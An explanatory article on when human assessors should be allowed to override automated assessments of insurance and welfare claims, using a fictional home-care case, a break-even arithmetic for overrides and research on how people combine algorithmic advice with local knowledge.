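# When assessors should be able to override automated assessments of claims

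## What it means to override an automated assessment

Insurers and public agencies use software to work out what a claim is worth or how much help a person gets. An *automated assessment* is the score, class, amount of money, or yes-or-no answer that such software computes from recorded facts about a claim. The software may apply fixed rules, such as a table of points, or a statistical model fitted to past cases. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) lists child welfare, criminal justice, job placement, housing and welfare benefits among the fields where public bodies rely on these tools.

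An *assessor* is the person who examines the claim or the claimant and who supplies information for the automated assessment, reviews it or decides on it. The assessor may be a nurse on a home visit, an adjuster inspecting a damaged roof, or a caseworker at a desk. Assessors sometimes learn something relevant to the claim that the software has no record of. An *override* is a decision by an authorised person to replace the system's result with another without changing the recorded facts. Whether and when assessors should have that power is disputed in several countries.

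### One claim from visit to appeal

Ruth Adler is 84 and lives alone. She applies for publicly funded help at home, and the agency sends a nurse, who spends an hour and a half with her and works through a form. Mrs Adler needs help with bathing (4 points) and dressing (2), cannot manage stairs (3) and has fallen twice in the past year (3). Her daughter lives nearby and comes every day, and the scheme takes off 5 points for a regular family carer. The nurse locks the form once every compulsory question has an answer, and only afterwards does she see the software's result of 7 points. A score below 5 brings 3 hours of help a week, a score from 5 to 9 brings 6 hours, and anything higher brings 11, so Mrs Adler gets 6 hours. An official approves the result and sends her a notice, which includes a deadline for challenging it. If she challenges it, another official looks at the case afresh.

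Mrs Adler, her points and her hours are fictional. The steps up to the official's decision follow the order in My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), a manual for assessors in Australia's aged-care scheme.

As the nurse is leaving, the daughter mentions that she is moving abroad in six weeks. The form has a question about whether a family carer helps now, but none about whether the help will last. Without the deduction, Mrs Adler would have 12 points and 11 hours.

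A human can fill any of four roles in this sequence. The nurse collects facts, and if the agency lets her attach a recommendation, she is also an adviser. The official who signs is the decider, at least formally, and whoever handles the challenge is a later reviewer. In a small insurance firm, one adjuster might collect, advise and decide. In a large agency, the decider may see only the form and the result, and won't learn of the remark on the doorstep unless the nurse has some way to pass it on.

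### Override, correction, escalation and appeal

The nurse or the official overrides the assessment if they award Mrs Adler 11 hours while the form still yields 6. The recorded answers stay unchanged because they are all true.

An *input correction* is a change to a recorded fact, after which the system computes a new result. Suppose the nurse had ticked "no falls" by mistake. The software would have calculated 4 points and 3 hours, and once she corrected the tick, it would calculate 7 points and 6 hours. This would not be a disagreement with the software. Corrections and overrides can both change the hours, but they are checked differently. A colleague can check this correction by finding out whether the person fell, whereas an override has to be judged by the assessor's reason for it.

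Where an agency forbids overrides, staff can use corrections as a substitute. The nurse could obtain 11 hours today by falsely deleting the daughter from the form. Bank staff have done much the same. Berg, Puri and Rocholl's *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examines lending decisions based only on recorded data, where loan officers had an incentive to lend in volume. The officers increasingly ran an application several times to move it over the cut-off, and loans that took more trials were more likely to default. A nurse has no sales target, so her motive would differ, but she could also change the inputs to get the result she wants.

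*Escalation* means passing a doubtful result to someone else who may change it. The nurse writes to her supervisor, gives the date of the daughter's departure and leaves the result unchanged. If the supervisor then sets 11 hours, the supervisor has made the override.

An *appeal* is a challenge that the claimant brings after the decision. Mrs Adler reads her notice, thinks of her daughter's move and asks the agency to reconsider. To do this, she has to notice that something is wrong, be able to put it in writing, and manage with 6 hours in the meantime. Agencies can run corrections and appeals as separate procedures with separate deadlines. In *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the official who made a decision has 42 days from that decision to request a correction,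 and the claimant has 28 days from receiving the notice to request a review.

### How much power an assessor may have

| Degree of power | What the nurse can do about the 6 hours |
|---|---|
| None | Record the facts and pass on the result; only Mrs Adler can contest it |
| Escalation only | Send the case to a supervisor, who may change the result or leave it |
| Override with approval | Propose 11 hours and give a reason; the award takes effect once a second person agrees |
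| Free override | Set 11 hours on her own authority |

Escalation and override with approval are easy to confuse because both involve a second person. In escalation, someone who has never met Mrs Adler works out what the result should be, whereas in override with approval, the nurse works it out and the second person checks her reasoning. Real schemes may also give assessors different powers over different results. Assessors using Australia's home-care tool, for example, can recommend certain short-term programmes but cannot change an ongoing level of support.

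An agency may let assessors override upward only, towards more help or a larger payment, or in both directions. With upward-only overrides, Mrs Adler cannot lose hours because a nurse had a low opinion of her, but every override costs the agency money. Allowing both lets the nurse lower an award when, for example, a son has just moved in to look after his mother, but it also exposes claimants to harsh assessors.

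### What counts as local knowledge

*Local knowledge* is relevant information about this claimant, place or moment that the assessor has and the system does not. It may be an unrecorded fact about the claimant, such as the daughter's move. It may also be about the place. Software that prices a damaged roof from a regional list will set the price too low in the weeks after a storm, when every roofer in the county is quoting double. An adjuster who has just phoned four of them knows this. An award of 11 hours of care is little use in a valley that no care provider will drive to. Local knowledge can also be a trained impression. A nurse with twenty years of home visits may be convinced that Mrs Adler is more confused than she seems from her answers, but be unable to explain why.

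Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic account of why a central authority lacks local knowledge. Hayek argued against central economic planning on the ground that much of what makes an economy work is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer or an estate agent's knowledge of an opportunity that will be gone next week. A planner has to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and those differences may be the ones that matter for a given decision. Society therefore benefits from local knowledge only if the person who holds it makes the decision or actively cooperates in making it.

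Hayek wrote that the "man on the spot" cannot decide solely from what he sees around him, because he also has to fit his decision into the wider economy. People who quote Hayek in favour of discretion tend to leave this out. In a market, prices give him the information he needs to do this. Mrs Adler's nurse has no such prices, and nothing on her screen shows how much longer another claimant will wait for each hour she adds. Hayek's argument is still a good reason to give her a say, but a weaker reason to let her make the final decision.

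Economists who study banks have since distinguished between hard and soft information, a distinction that fits claims more closely. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, define hard information as almost always numerical, easy to store and transmit, and having the same meaning for the receiver as for the collector. Soft information is difficult to reduce to a number, and part of its meaning depends on who collected it and under what circumstances. The two are ends of a continuum. A lender can give every borrower a score for honesty, but the score stays soft unless one officer's 3 means the same as another's. An organisation can separate collecting hard information from deciding, because the collector need not understand what the decision is. The person who collects soft information is often also the one who makes the decision.

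A claims system that computes hours from a form depends on that separation, so it needs hard information. Organisations can sometimes turn soft information into hard information. Liberti and Petersen describe how American credit bureaus in the nineteenth century gathered facts and rumours from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two ratings per firm, one for its net worth and the other for its ability and willingness to repay. Merchants could then sell on credit to customers they had never met. But some of the content is lost in the process, and Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) say that research on lending has not settled whether soft information can be hardened successfully.

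Local knowledge and soft information overlap, but they are not the same. The date the daughter left is hard information, like any fact on the form, and the agency could easily add a question about it. An insurer could update its roof prices every week. These facts are missing because nobody foresaw the question or because a price list went out of date. Better software would recover some of them but not all, since an assessor often cannot tell before a visit what will matter. No new question would capture an assessor's trained impression, which is also the kind of local knowledge that a second person finds hardest to check.

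Sympathy is a difficult case for the definition. Suppose the nurse feels that Mrs Adler deserves 11 hours only because she likes her. The feeling arose on the spot and isn't recorded on the form, but it is not local knowledge because it isn't relevant to the claim. Mrs Adler would need just as much help if she were disagreeable. Saxena and colleagues, who spent eight months observing a child-welfare agency, treat professional expertise and value judgments as separate parts of the discretion that front-line staff exercise. The trained impression belongs to expertise, and sympathy belongs to values. A conviction that the scheme gives everybody too little also belongs to values. It may well be correct, but it is a reason to change the scheme and has nothing to do with Mrs Adler in particular.

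A rough test is whether the assessor can name something that would change the right result for any claimant in the same position. "Her carer leaves in six weeks" passes, and so does "She is more confused than she lets on", even if the nurse cannot list the cues. "She deserves it" fails. If the nurse's sympathy began with something she saw, such as an empty fridge, that observation is local knowledge and belongs in her reasons. Assessors can still misread themselves when they apply this test. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, 2018) found that using soft information at a large credit union led to worse loans when the loan officers were busy, before weekends, around national holidays, and when officer and borrower shared an identity. Some of what those officers took for insight was probably haste or sympathy.

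### Consistency, noise and bias

Much of the case for computing results rests on *consistency*, meaning that similar claims get similar results whoever assesses them. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. For example, two nurses visit Mrs Adler in the same week, and one would give her 6 hours and the other 11. *Bias* is error that goes in the same direction on average, for everyone or for one group, as when a scheme gives rural claimants an hour too few. Noise may cancel out across an agency's budget, but Mrs Adler still gets fewer hours if the stricter nurse assesses her.

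Software that applies one rule to the same answers removes noise from the calculation, but the answers themselves can still be noisy, since nurses can differ over what counts as needing help with bathing. The software also doesn't correct bias in the rule, so a tool can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. The consultancy Taylor Fry distinguished reliability from validity when it reviewed trial data for the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. An instrument is reliable if it gives the same results each time in the same setting with the same type of people, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

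*Automation bias* is the tendency of people who use such a tool to accept its result with less scrutiny than it deserves. A nurse shows this bias if she remembers the daughter's remark but clicks "accept" anyway because she assumes the computer has taken such things into account.

### The dispute over overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, describes the disagreement over whether overrides add valuable private information or reintroduce human biases and mistakes.

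Those who favour overrides can point out that claimants with the same answers on a form may have different circumstances, so treating them the same is not always consistent. For example, two women with identical answers may each get 6 hours of care, even though one will lose her carer in six weeks. An override would let the assessor take into account this difference that the form did not record.

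The objection is that agencies turned to software partly because assessors differ. One nurse hears the daughter's remark and awards 11 hours. Another hears the same remark from another daughter, thinks that families usually sort something out, and leaves the 6 hours unchanged. Two claimants in the same position then get different help because they had different nurses. An agency that lets assessors override the software to take account of new information also makes it possible for them to override it on a whim.

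Each side can accept what the other describes. They disagree about how often assessors have relevant knowledge and how well they use it, and the answer can vary between assessors. Among the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better.

The *override rate* is the share of automated results that assessors replace, and *override precision* is the share of overrides that improve the result. If assessors replace 80 results out of 1,000 and improve 50 of them, the override rate is 8% and the precision is 62.5%. The rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because a low rate may reflect accurate software, automation bias or a tedious approval form. Precision is closer to what an agency wants to know, but measuring it requires someone to establish the right result independently of both the software and the assessor.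 Precision also omits the size of each gain or loss, and any claims among the other 920 in which an assessor knew something important but let the result stand.

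## In theory, when a departure from the system improves the decision

### The broken leg

The best-known example in favour of overriding comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who used it in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and again in a 1957 article. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, so she should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) quotes a later version by the surgeon Atul Gawande, who adds that no formula can account for every such exceptional event.

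Hardly anyone disagrees that a broken leg justifies overriding the formula, because the fact has an unusual combination of features. It is rare, so whoever built the formula had few or no examples from which to estimate its effect. It is easy to check, and it is decisive, since a man with his leg in plaster will probably stay at home however much he likes films. It is also absent from the formula, so the observer isn't counting it twice. If she knew only that he had looked tired on Tuesday, she would have a weaker case for overriding the formula. Tiredness is common, hard to verify and only weakly related to going out, and a formula that includes his working hours may already reflect it.

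The move abroad by Mrs Adler's daughter is a fairly good example of a broken-leg case. Few family carers move abroad in any given month, a plane ticket would prove the move, losing the carer removes the whole 5-point deduction, and the form has no question about such a move.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. His evidence was a review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case. In a 1996 preface, partly reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a later count of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician. If clinicians had often spotted decisive facts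 outside the formula, their extra information should have put them ahead. These studies give reason to doubt unaided judgement, but they are only indirect evidence about overrides, because an assessor with the power to override sees the formula's result and can leave it alone.

A study by Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein also describe, comes closer. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Each model keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores and drops every departure from it, so the departures must have done more harm than good. The clinicians made these departures even though they saw only test scores and could not have learned of anything like a broken leg.

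### The break-even condition

Whether overriding helps depends on how many wrong results it mends and how many right ones it spoils. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of wrong results that the assessor overrides, and *f* the share of right results that she overrides. Assume for now that both kinds of error do equal harm, and that an override always mends a wrong result and always spoils a right one. This is automatically true of yes-or-no decisions. Overriding then reduces the number of errors only if

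h × e > f × (1 − e)

The table applies this to 1,000 claims and an assessor who catches 60% of the wrong results.

| System's error rate (e) | Share of right results overridden (f) | Errors before | Mended | Spoiled | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 2% | 1% | 20 | 12 | about 10 | about 18 |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

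If the system gets 10% of claims wrong and an assessor corrects 60% of those errors, she corrects 60 errors in every 1,000 claims. She breaks even when f, the share of correct results she wrongly changes, is 60 out of 900, or about 6.7%. If she wrongly changes 10% of the correct results, she raises the total number of errors by 30%, because there are nine correct results for every error. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the break-even value of f falls to 12 out of 980, or about 1.2%.

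Overrides improve decisions overall only if h/f exceeds (1 − e)/e, where h is the share of wrong results the assessor overrides, f is the share of right results she overrides, and e is the system's error rate. If the system errs in 10% of claims, she must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one. If it errs in 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely. An assessor who overrides 60% of wrong results and 5% of right ones has a ratio of 12, so the same skill improves decisions at the 10% error rate but worsens them at 2%. The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases, where even a good test produces mostly false alarms.

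Under these assumptions, overrides break even at an override precision of 50%. In the table's first row, the assessor makes 105 overrides, of which 60 are improvements, so her precision is 57%. In the second row, it is 40%. An agency might respond by limiting the number of overrides, hoping that assessors will save them for the clearest cases.

When an agency's software improves, h and f may change too, so the improvement alone doesn't justify withdrawing the power to override. If the error rate falls because the agency has added a question about whether the family carer will stay, the software no longer makes the errors that the nurse used to catch when visiting, and h probably falls. But if the agency has corrected a badly chosen weight in the points table, the remaining errors are more likely to involve things that only a visitor can see, and h may rise.

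Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study when a human check is likely to be worth having. In one example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager, who knows that the station round the corner charges $4.80, caps the price at $5.00. They show that such a cap usually adds nothing if the software's decisions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate. It can help, even with plenty of data, if the software lacks relevant knowledge such as competitors' prices, assumes the wrong relationship between the quantities, or works from faulty data. The insurer's out-of-date roof prices are an example of missing knowledge. If the data are faulty, correcting the input is usually better than an override. The cap is a rule of thumb, so it is closer to a check for unreasonable results than to an override based on knowledge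 of a particular claimant.

Counting errors is misleading when the result is an amount. If the right award is 8 hours and the software gives 6, a nurse who raises it to 11 has spotted an error but increased it from 2 hours to 3. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give a more general condition. The expected outcome is what would happen if the organisation carried out every recommendation automatically, plus the gain or loss from people's departures. Overriding helps if departures produce a net gain, which depends on how often people depart and how much each departure gains or loses.

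### When a wrongful refusal costs more than an overpayment

Suppose that refusing an entitled claimant does *r* units of harm and paying someone who isn't entitled does *p* units. Overturning a refusal gains r if the refusal was wrong and loses p if it was right. If e, h and f now refer to refusals only, overturning them helps when

h × e × r > f × (1 − e) × p

Suppose a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as an overpayment, while 10% of refusals are still wrong (e) and the assessor still overturns 60% of those (h). She can then overturn up to about 26.7% of the correct refusals before she does net harm, compared with 6.7% when the two errors are equally harmful. If e and h are the same for payments, she can overturn only about 1.7% of the correct payments. To avoid net harm, at least one in five of her changes from refusal to payment must be right, compared with four in five of her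 changes from payment to refusal.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a general rule that leads to the same figures. A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected harm should compare the probability of each error with the ratio of the harms. For claims, this means paying whenever the claimant has at least a p / (p + r) chance of being entitled, which is 20% in the example.

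This is an argument for upward-only overrides, but its strength depends on the ratio, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Extra hours for Mrs Adler may lengthen another person's wait. An overpayment can also hurt the person who receives it, if the agency demands the money back after she has spent it. The agency should set the ratio, because otherwise each nurse will apply her own. If the software already resolves doubtful cases in claimants' favour, fewer of its refusals will be wrong, which lowers e among refusals and leaves fewer errors for upward overrides to correct.

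### What a conversation can add to a fixed form

The break-even condition takes h as given. Iakovlev and Liang ask how much anyone should expect to gain from looking into a person's context.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a long list of yes-or-no facts describes each person, and some function of those facts gives the right result. A human evaluator and an algorithm both know a few standard facts, such as a patient's symptoms. The algorithm also uses a large share of the remaining facts, the same ones for everybody. The human learns a smaller share but can learn different facts about different people, as an interviewer does when one answer prompts the next question. They favour the human evaluator by assuming that the conversation always brings out the facts that serve the person best. They define the *value of context* as the person's gain from an evaluation that includes those facts, compared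 with one based on the standard facts alone.

Context can be very valuable. In one of the paper's examples there are 100 facts, and the right result is +*c* if the first two match and −*c* if they differ. An evaluator who knows only the first fact can do no better than guess zero. Learning the second gives the right result, and the other 98 don't affect it. The daughter's move has a similar effect, because it changes what "a family carer helps" implies about the hours Mrs Adler will need.

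Even so, Iakovlev and Liang prove that the *expected* value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows. They assume that nobody knows in advance how the non-standard facts bear on the result, and that people do not become more predictable merely because the list is longer. The value shrinks because an evaluator has to average over everything she hasn't learned. If there are 20 non-standard facts and a conversation reveals two of them, she averages over 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations of the other 18. Averages over so many combinations are nearly the same, whichever two facts came up. There are 211 ways to reveal two facts or fewer, but picking the best of 211 nearly identical averages gains very little. A longer list offers more ways to choose, but this effect is weaker than that of bringing the averages closer together.

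A person who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore prefer the algorithm once the list of facts is long enough, even if the alternative is an ideal conversation with a human. Under mild conditions, a list of 14 facts is enough if the algorithm receives 90% of them and the human 10%. A claimant who fears a low award more than she would welcome a high one should choose the human, because an evaluator who knows less about her will stay closer to the average. So someone might want a human assessor without thinking that humans are more accurate.

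The theorem can fail when the relevant facts are few enough to learn in one conversation, or when somebody already knows what a fact implies. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 disaster. A broken leg or the departure of a carer is the same kind of fact, so the theorem does not undermine Meehl's example. It counts against assessors who gather details on a visit, such as the state of the garden or the number of family photographs, and hope that they mean something.

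Some of the model's assumptions fit claims poorly. Its evaluators both reason perfectly, and its algorithm has 90% of the facts that might matter, far more than a home-care form with a dozen questions would collect. Iakovlev and Liang also exclude cases where the human has information that the algorithm cannot have. They offer an interpretation closer to overriding, in which the standard facts are the software's inputs and a human supervisor suggests additional ones. Under the same assumptions, the additional inputs typically make little difference.

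The Chernobyl exception does not straightforwardly support overrides, because if everybody knows what a fact implies, the agency can add a question about it to the form. Overrides are most useful for facts that are too rare to justify a question but have an obvious effect once someone mentions them.

### How a recommendation can stop people using what they know

An assessor may know something that should change an automated result and still let the result stand. McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 paper models a decision-maker who has private information, sees a recommendation, and suffers an extra personal penalty if she departs from it and turns out to be wrong.

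An official who considers a wrongful refusal and an overpayment equally bad, and who faces no blame for errors, pays whenever she thinks the claimant is at least 50% likely to be entitled. Suppose the software recommends refusal, and she would be blamed for wrongly paying against its advice. If she considers that blame twice as bad as the error itself, the chance of error she will accept falls from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 1/4, so she pays only if she is at least 75% sure. She will refuse a claimant whom she considers 70% likely to be entitled. This differs from automation bias, because she has examined the case and disagrees with the software.

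The penalty for a departure may be institutional, such as an audit or lawsuit, or psychological. McLaughlin and Spiess draw on prospect theory, which holds that people compare outcomes with a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, the official in the example has to be two-thirds sure before she pays, even if no auditor will look at the file.

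McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if a person's priorities initially match the organisation's, making it more burdensome for that person to depart from a recommendation never improves decisions from the organisation's point of view and generally makes them worse. In some settings any recommendation is worse than none, for instance when the burden is high and the software has much less information than the person. In the break-even condition, the burden lowers both h and f, and the organisation loses more from the missed corrections than it gains from the avoided mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that a burden on departures may improve decisions if the priorities did not match to begin with. A nurse who overrides out of sympathy is one example. A tedious approval form could therefore help or harm, depending on whether assessors share the organisation's priorities.

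Their remedy is to withhold the software's recommendation when its result is uncertain. If the decision-maker faces no personal penalty in those cases, some way of giving and withholding recommendations will do at least as well as both the person alone and the software alone. A claims agency could apply this by showing no result for scores close to a cut-off. This would not have helped Mrs Adler, because her 7 points lie in the middle of the band from 5 to 9 and nothing in the recorded facts would have marked her case as doubtful. Software can estimate its uncertainty only from the facts it has, and those did not include what the nurse knew.

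McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested related ideas in an online experiment. Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several recommendation algorithms, assigned at random. The best of these was designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure themselves. Participants who used it did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. That is encouraging, though the task was artificial and such results are uncommon. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithms, in which people with algorithms did best in only 16.

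### Whether assessors can trust their intuition

The nurse can check a departure date by asking to see a ticket, but neither she nor her supervisor can check her impression that Mrs Adler is more confused than she seems. Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, mostly agreed on when to trust such impressions. They argue that an intuition deserves trust if the surroundings are regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and if the person has had a real opportunity to learn those regularities. The cues don't have to predict every outcome. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands but still wins money over time. Learning requires immediate and accurate feedback, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

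Researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but who at first couldn't explain how. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and drew up a list of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and created a training programme. An assessor who can't explain her decision may therefore still have reasons for it, and patient questioning may bring them out.

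As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews, and felt that he knew each of them and could predict how they would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but even then the feeling did not weaken. He called this the *illusion of validity*. An agency that approves overrides because the assessor sounds confident is relying on poor evidence.

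Researchers don't seem to have measured directly whether claims assessors work in regular surroundings with prompt feedback, so the answer has to come from the nature of the work, and it probably varies by type of claim. An adjuster who inspects roofs has fairly good conditions for learning. Roofs fail in a limited number of ways, and the builder's invoice arrives within weeks, though the adjuster learns from it only if the insurer passes it on. A nurse who assesses home-care needs has worse conditions. She sees some regular patterns, since people who are unsteady on their feet tend to fall. But she may visit each person only once, another official makes the decision, and no later event will reveal how many hours of care would have been right. She could become very confident over twenty years of such visits without gaining much skill.

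The feedback assessors get may also be lopsided. In their 2022 paper, McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a judge who jails a harmless defendant rarely faces scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, an audit can reveal an overpayment, but a wrongful refusal goes unnoticed if the claimant does not appeal. Assessors who learn only from the errors they hear about would learn to be too strict. Overriding can also hide information. Chen and colleagues mention a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which someone who can overrule an algorithm may never find out whether its decisions were better than hers.

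All this matters less when the override rests on a plain fact. The nurse needs no special intuition to understand that a daughter who lives abroad cannot come every day, and she can use the scheme's own points table to turn that fact into a number of hours. An assessor who applies the existing scale to a fact that the form left out exercises far less judgement than one who starts from her own sense of how much help a person needs.

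### The argument from individual consideration

One argument for overrides does not depend on whether they reduce errors. It can be set out in four steps.

1. What a claimant is entitled to depends on her own circumstances, and not on those of other people who gave the same answers.
2. An agency that decides her claim therefore has a duty to consider any relevant circumstance that comes to its attention.
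3. Software that computes a result from a fixed list of facts cannot take account of a circumstance outside the list.
4. The agency must therefore give some person the power to consider that circumstance and change the result.

If an agency's overrides correct 60 errors and introduce 60 others, the total number of errors stays the same. One could still argue that the agency treats its claimants better than one with no overrides, because someone with the power to act has listened to them.

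The four steps concern what the agency owes the claimant, not what it can predict about her, so they don't need the claim about statistics that people sometimes use to support this conclusion. The psychologist Gordon Allport made that claim in the 1940s, in a passage that Meehl quoted. He objected to reasoning that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. His objection is a poor reason to ignore the formula, because the agency has to decide one way or the other, and if it knows nothing else about the person, it will be wrong less often by assuming that the person will do what the 80% did.

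The strength of the first step depends on the rules of the scheme. If the law entitles Mrs Adler to the help she needs, the form is a way of measuring that need and can get it wrong. If the law entitles her to whatever the form yields, she is entitled to 6 hours and the daughter's move is irrelevant, just as a man of 64 has no claim to a pension that starts at 65, however worn out he is. Legislators sometimes have good reasons to choose the second kind of rule, since it is cheap to run and lets people know in advance what they will get.

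The duty in the second step covers only circumstances that come to the agency's attention, because no agency could investigate everything about everyone. But this favours claimants who talk freely or have a relative to talk for them. The conclusion also requires only that *some* person can change the result, such as a supervisor who receives escalated cases. An official who hears appeals might also suffice, although the claimant would then have to notice the problem herself.

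The main objection is that the agency also owes its claimants equal treatment. An override rightly gives Mrs Adler more hours than a woman whose daughter is staying, but another woman whose daughter is also about to emigrate may still get 6 hours because her nurse was in a hurry and never heard about the move. The agency could treat the two equally by giving both 6 hours, but then neither would have enough help. Whether that is fairer depends partly on where the extra hours come from. If the budget is fixed, somebody else waits longer for each hour Mrs Adler gains, and that person has had no chance to put her case to the nurse.

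The agency can partly meet both duties if it treats the reason for an override as a rule for later cases. Once a supervisor has accepted "her carer leaves in six weeks" as a reason, every nurse can ask about it, and the second woman gets her 11 hours as well. This works only for reasons an assessor can put into words. If the nurse only senses that Mrs Adler is confused, her colleagues have no rule to apply to the next claimant, and the agency has to choose between acting on what one nurse noticed and treating everyone who gave the same answers alike.

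## Experiments on people who know something the system does not

An agency's records show which results assessors replaced, but not what those assessors would have done with different information or a different screen. Experiments can show this because the researchers decide at random who sees what. In several recent experiments, people who had information that an algorithm lacked forecast sales, read X-rays or selected students, and the researchers measured how they used the algorithm's advice. None of the participants assessed claims, but like the nurse, they had to combine a computed result with something else they knew.

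### Averaging with the algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions, and for some products they also had useful private information (what a claims office would call local knowledge). The researchers expected participants to use what they call *naïve advice weighting*, which means taking a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights for every product, whether or not they have private information about it.

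Suppose an insurer's software prices the repair of a damaged roof at $10,000, and the adjuster always settles halfway between that price and her own estimate. In a storm week, she bases her estimate on what four roofers have told her by phone they are charging, while in an ordinary week she calls nobody and relies on intuition.

| | Storm week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | $16,000 | $10,000 |
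| Software's price | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Adjuster's own estimate | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| Halfway between the two | $13,000 | $11,000 |
| Error if she accepts the software's price | $6,000 | $0 |
| Error if she goes halfway | $3,000 | $1,000 |

If the assessor sets a price halfway between her own estimate and the software's, she makes only half the adjustment she should in a storm week, given what she learned on the phone, and she changes a price that was already right in an ordinary week. If one claim in ten comes from a storm week, this produces $12,000 of error over ten claims, compared with $6,000 if she accepts the software's price every time.

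If she relied wholly on her own estimates, she would get the storm claim right but add $18,000 of error on the other nine. She could eliminate the error by using her own estimate for the storm claim and the software's price for the other nine. But the best fixed weight for her estimates is zero, so an insurer that looked only at her average results might conclude that she knows nothing useful.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants tended to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and departed too far from it when they had none.

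*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known experimental findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still does better than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that lay people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a human. If people give an algorithm's advice a fixed weight, the same assessor can trust it too little in ordinary weeks and too much in storm weeks, which would help reconcile the findings. Telling her to trust the software more would improve her decisions in ordinary weeks but worsen them in storm weeks.

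### Telling people what the algorithm uses

Balakrishnan and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was *feature transparency*, which means telling people which pieces of information the algorithm uses. This is possible even when no one can explain how the algorithm combines them. It cut prediction error by 25%, because participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm.

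In the most effective remedy, the researchers steered participants away from averaging two predictions and towards departing from the system's prediction only on the basis of their private information. This cut prediction error by 34%. An adjuster who followed the same method would start from $10,000 and ask what she knows that the price list leaves out. She would add $6,000 for extra labour costs in the storm week and leave the price alone in the ordinary week, when she knows nothing that the list omits.

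Feature transparency is a modest kind of explanation, and the result should not be extended to other kinds. A screen explaining why Mrs Adler scored 7 points would list what the form counted, but the nurse needs to know what the scheme did not ask. She already knows this because she filled in the form, whereas the official who approves the award may see only the score. If the software also draws on hospital records or past claims, even the nurse cannot tell whether it has already counted what she is about to add.

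Double counting can happen even with a full list of inputs, because software that has no entry for "confused" may get much of the same information from a question about managing medicines.

### Asking for an adjustment

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong tested a similar idea some years earlier, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021). They considered organisations that feed human judgement into an algorithm as one more input, which can improve its predictions even if the humans are less accurate than the algorithm on their own. Such an organisation would normally ask people for a *direct forecast*, such as the cost of a roof. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed asking instead for a *private information adjustment*, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for what the person knows and it does not.

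The two questions would produce the same estimate if people never made random errors. But forecasters are inconsistent, and a direct forecast makes them redo work that the algorithm already does well. Suppose the adjuster estimates that a roof will cost $17,500 and the software estimates $10,000. Nobody can tell how much of the $7,500 difference comes from her phone calls and how much from a mistake in measuring the roof. If she instead says "add $6,000, because roofers are charging that much above the list", the measuring error doesn't affect the estimate.

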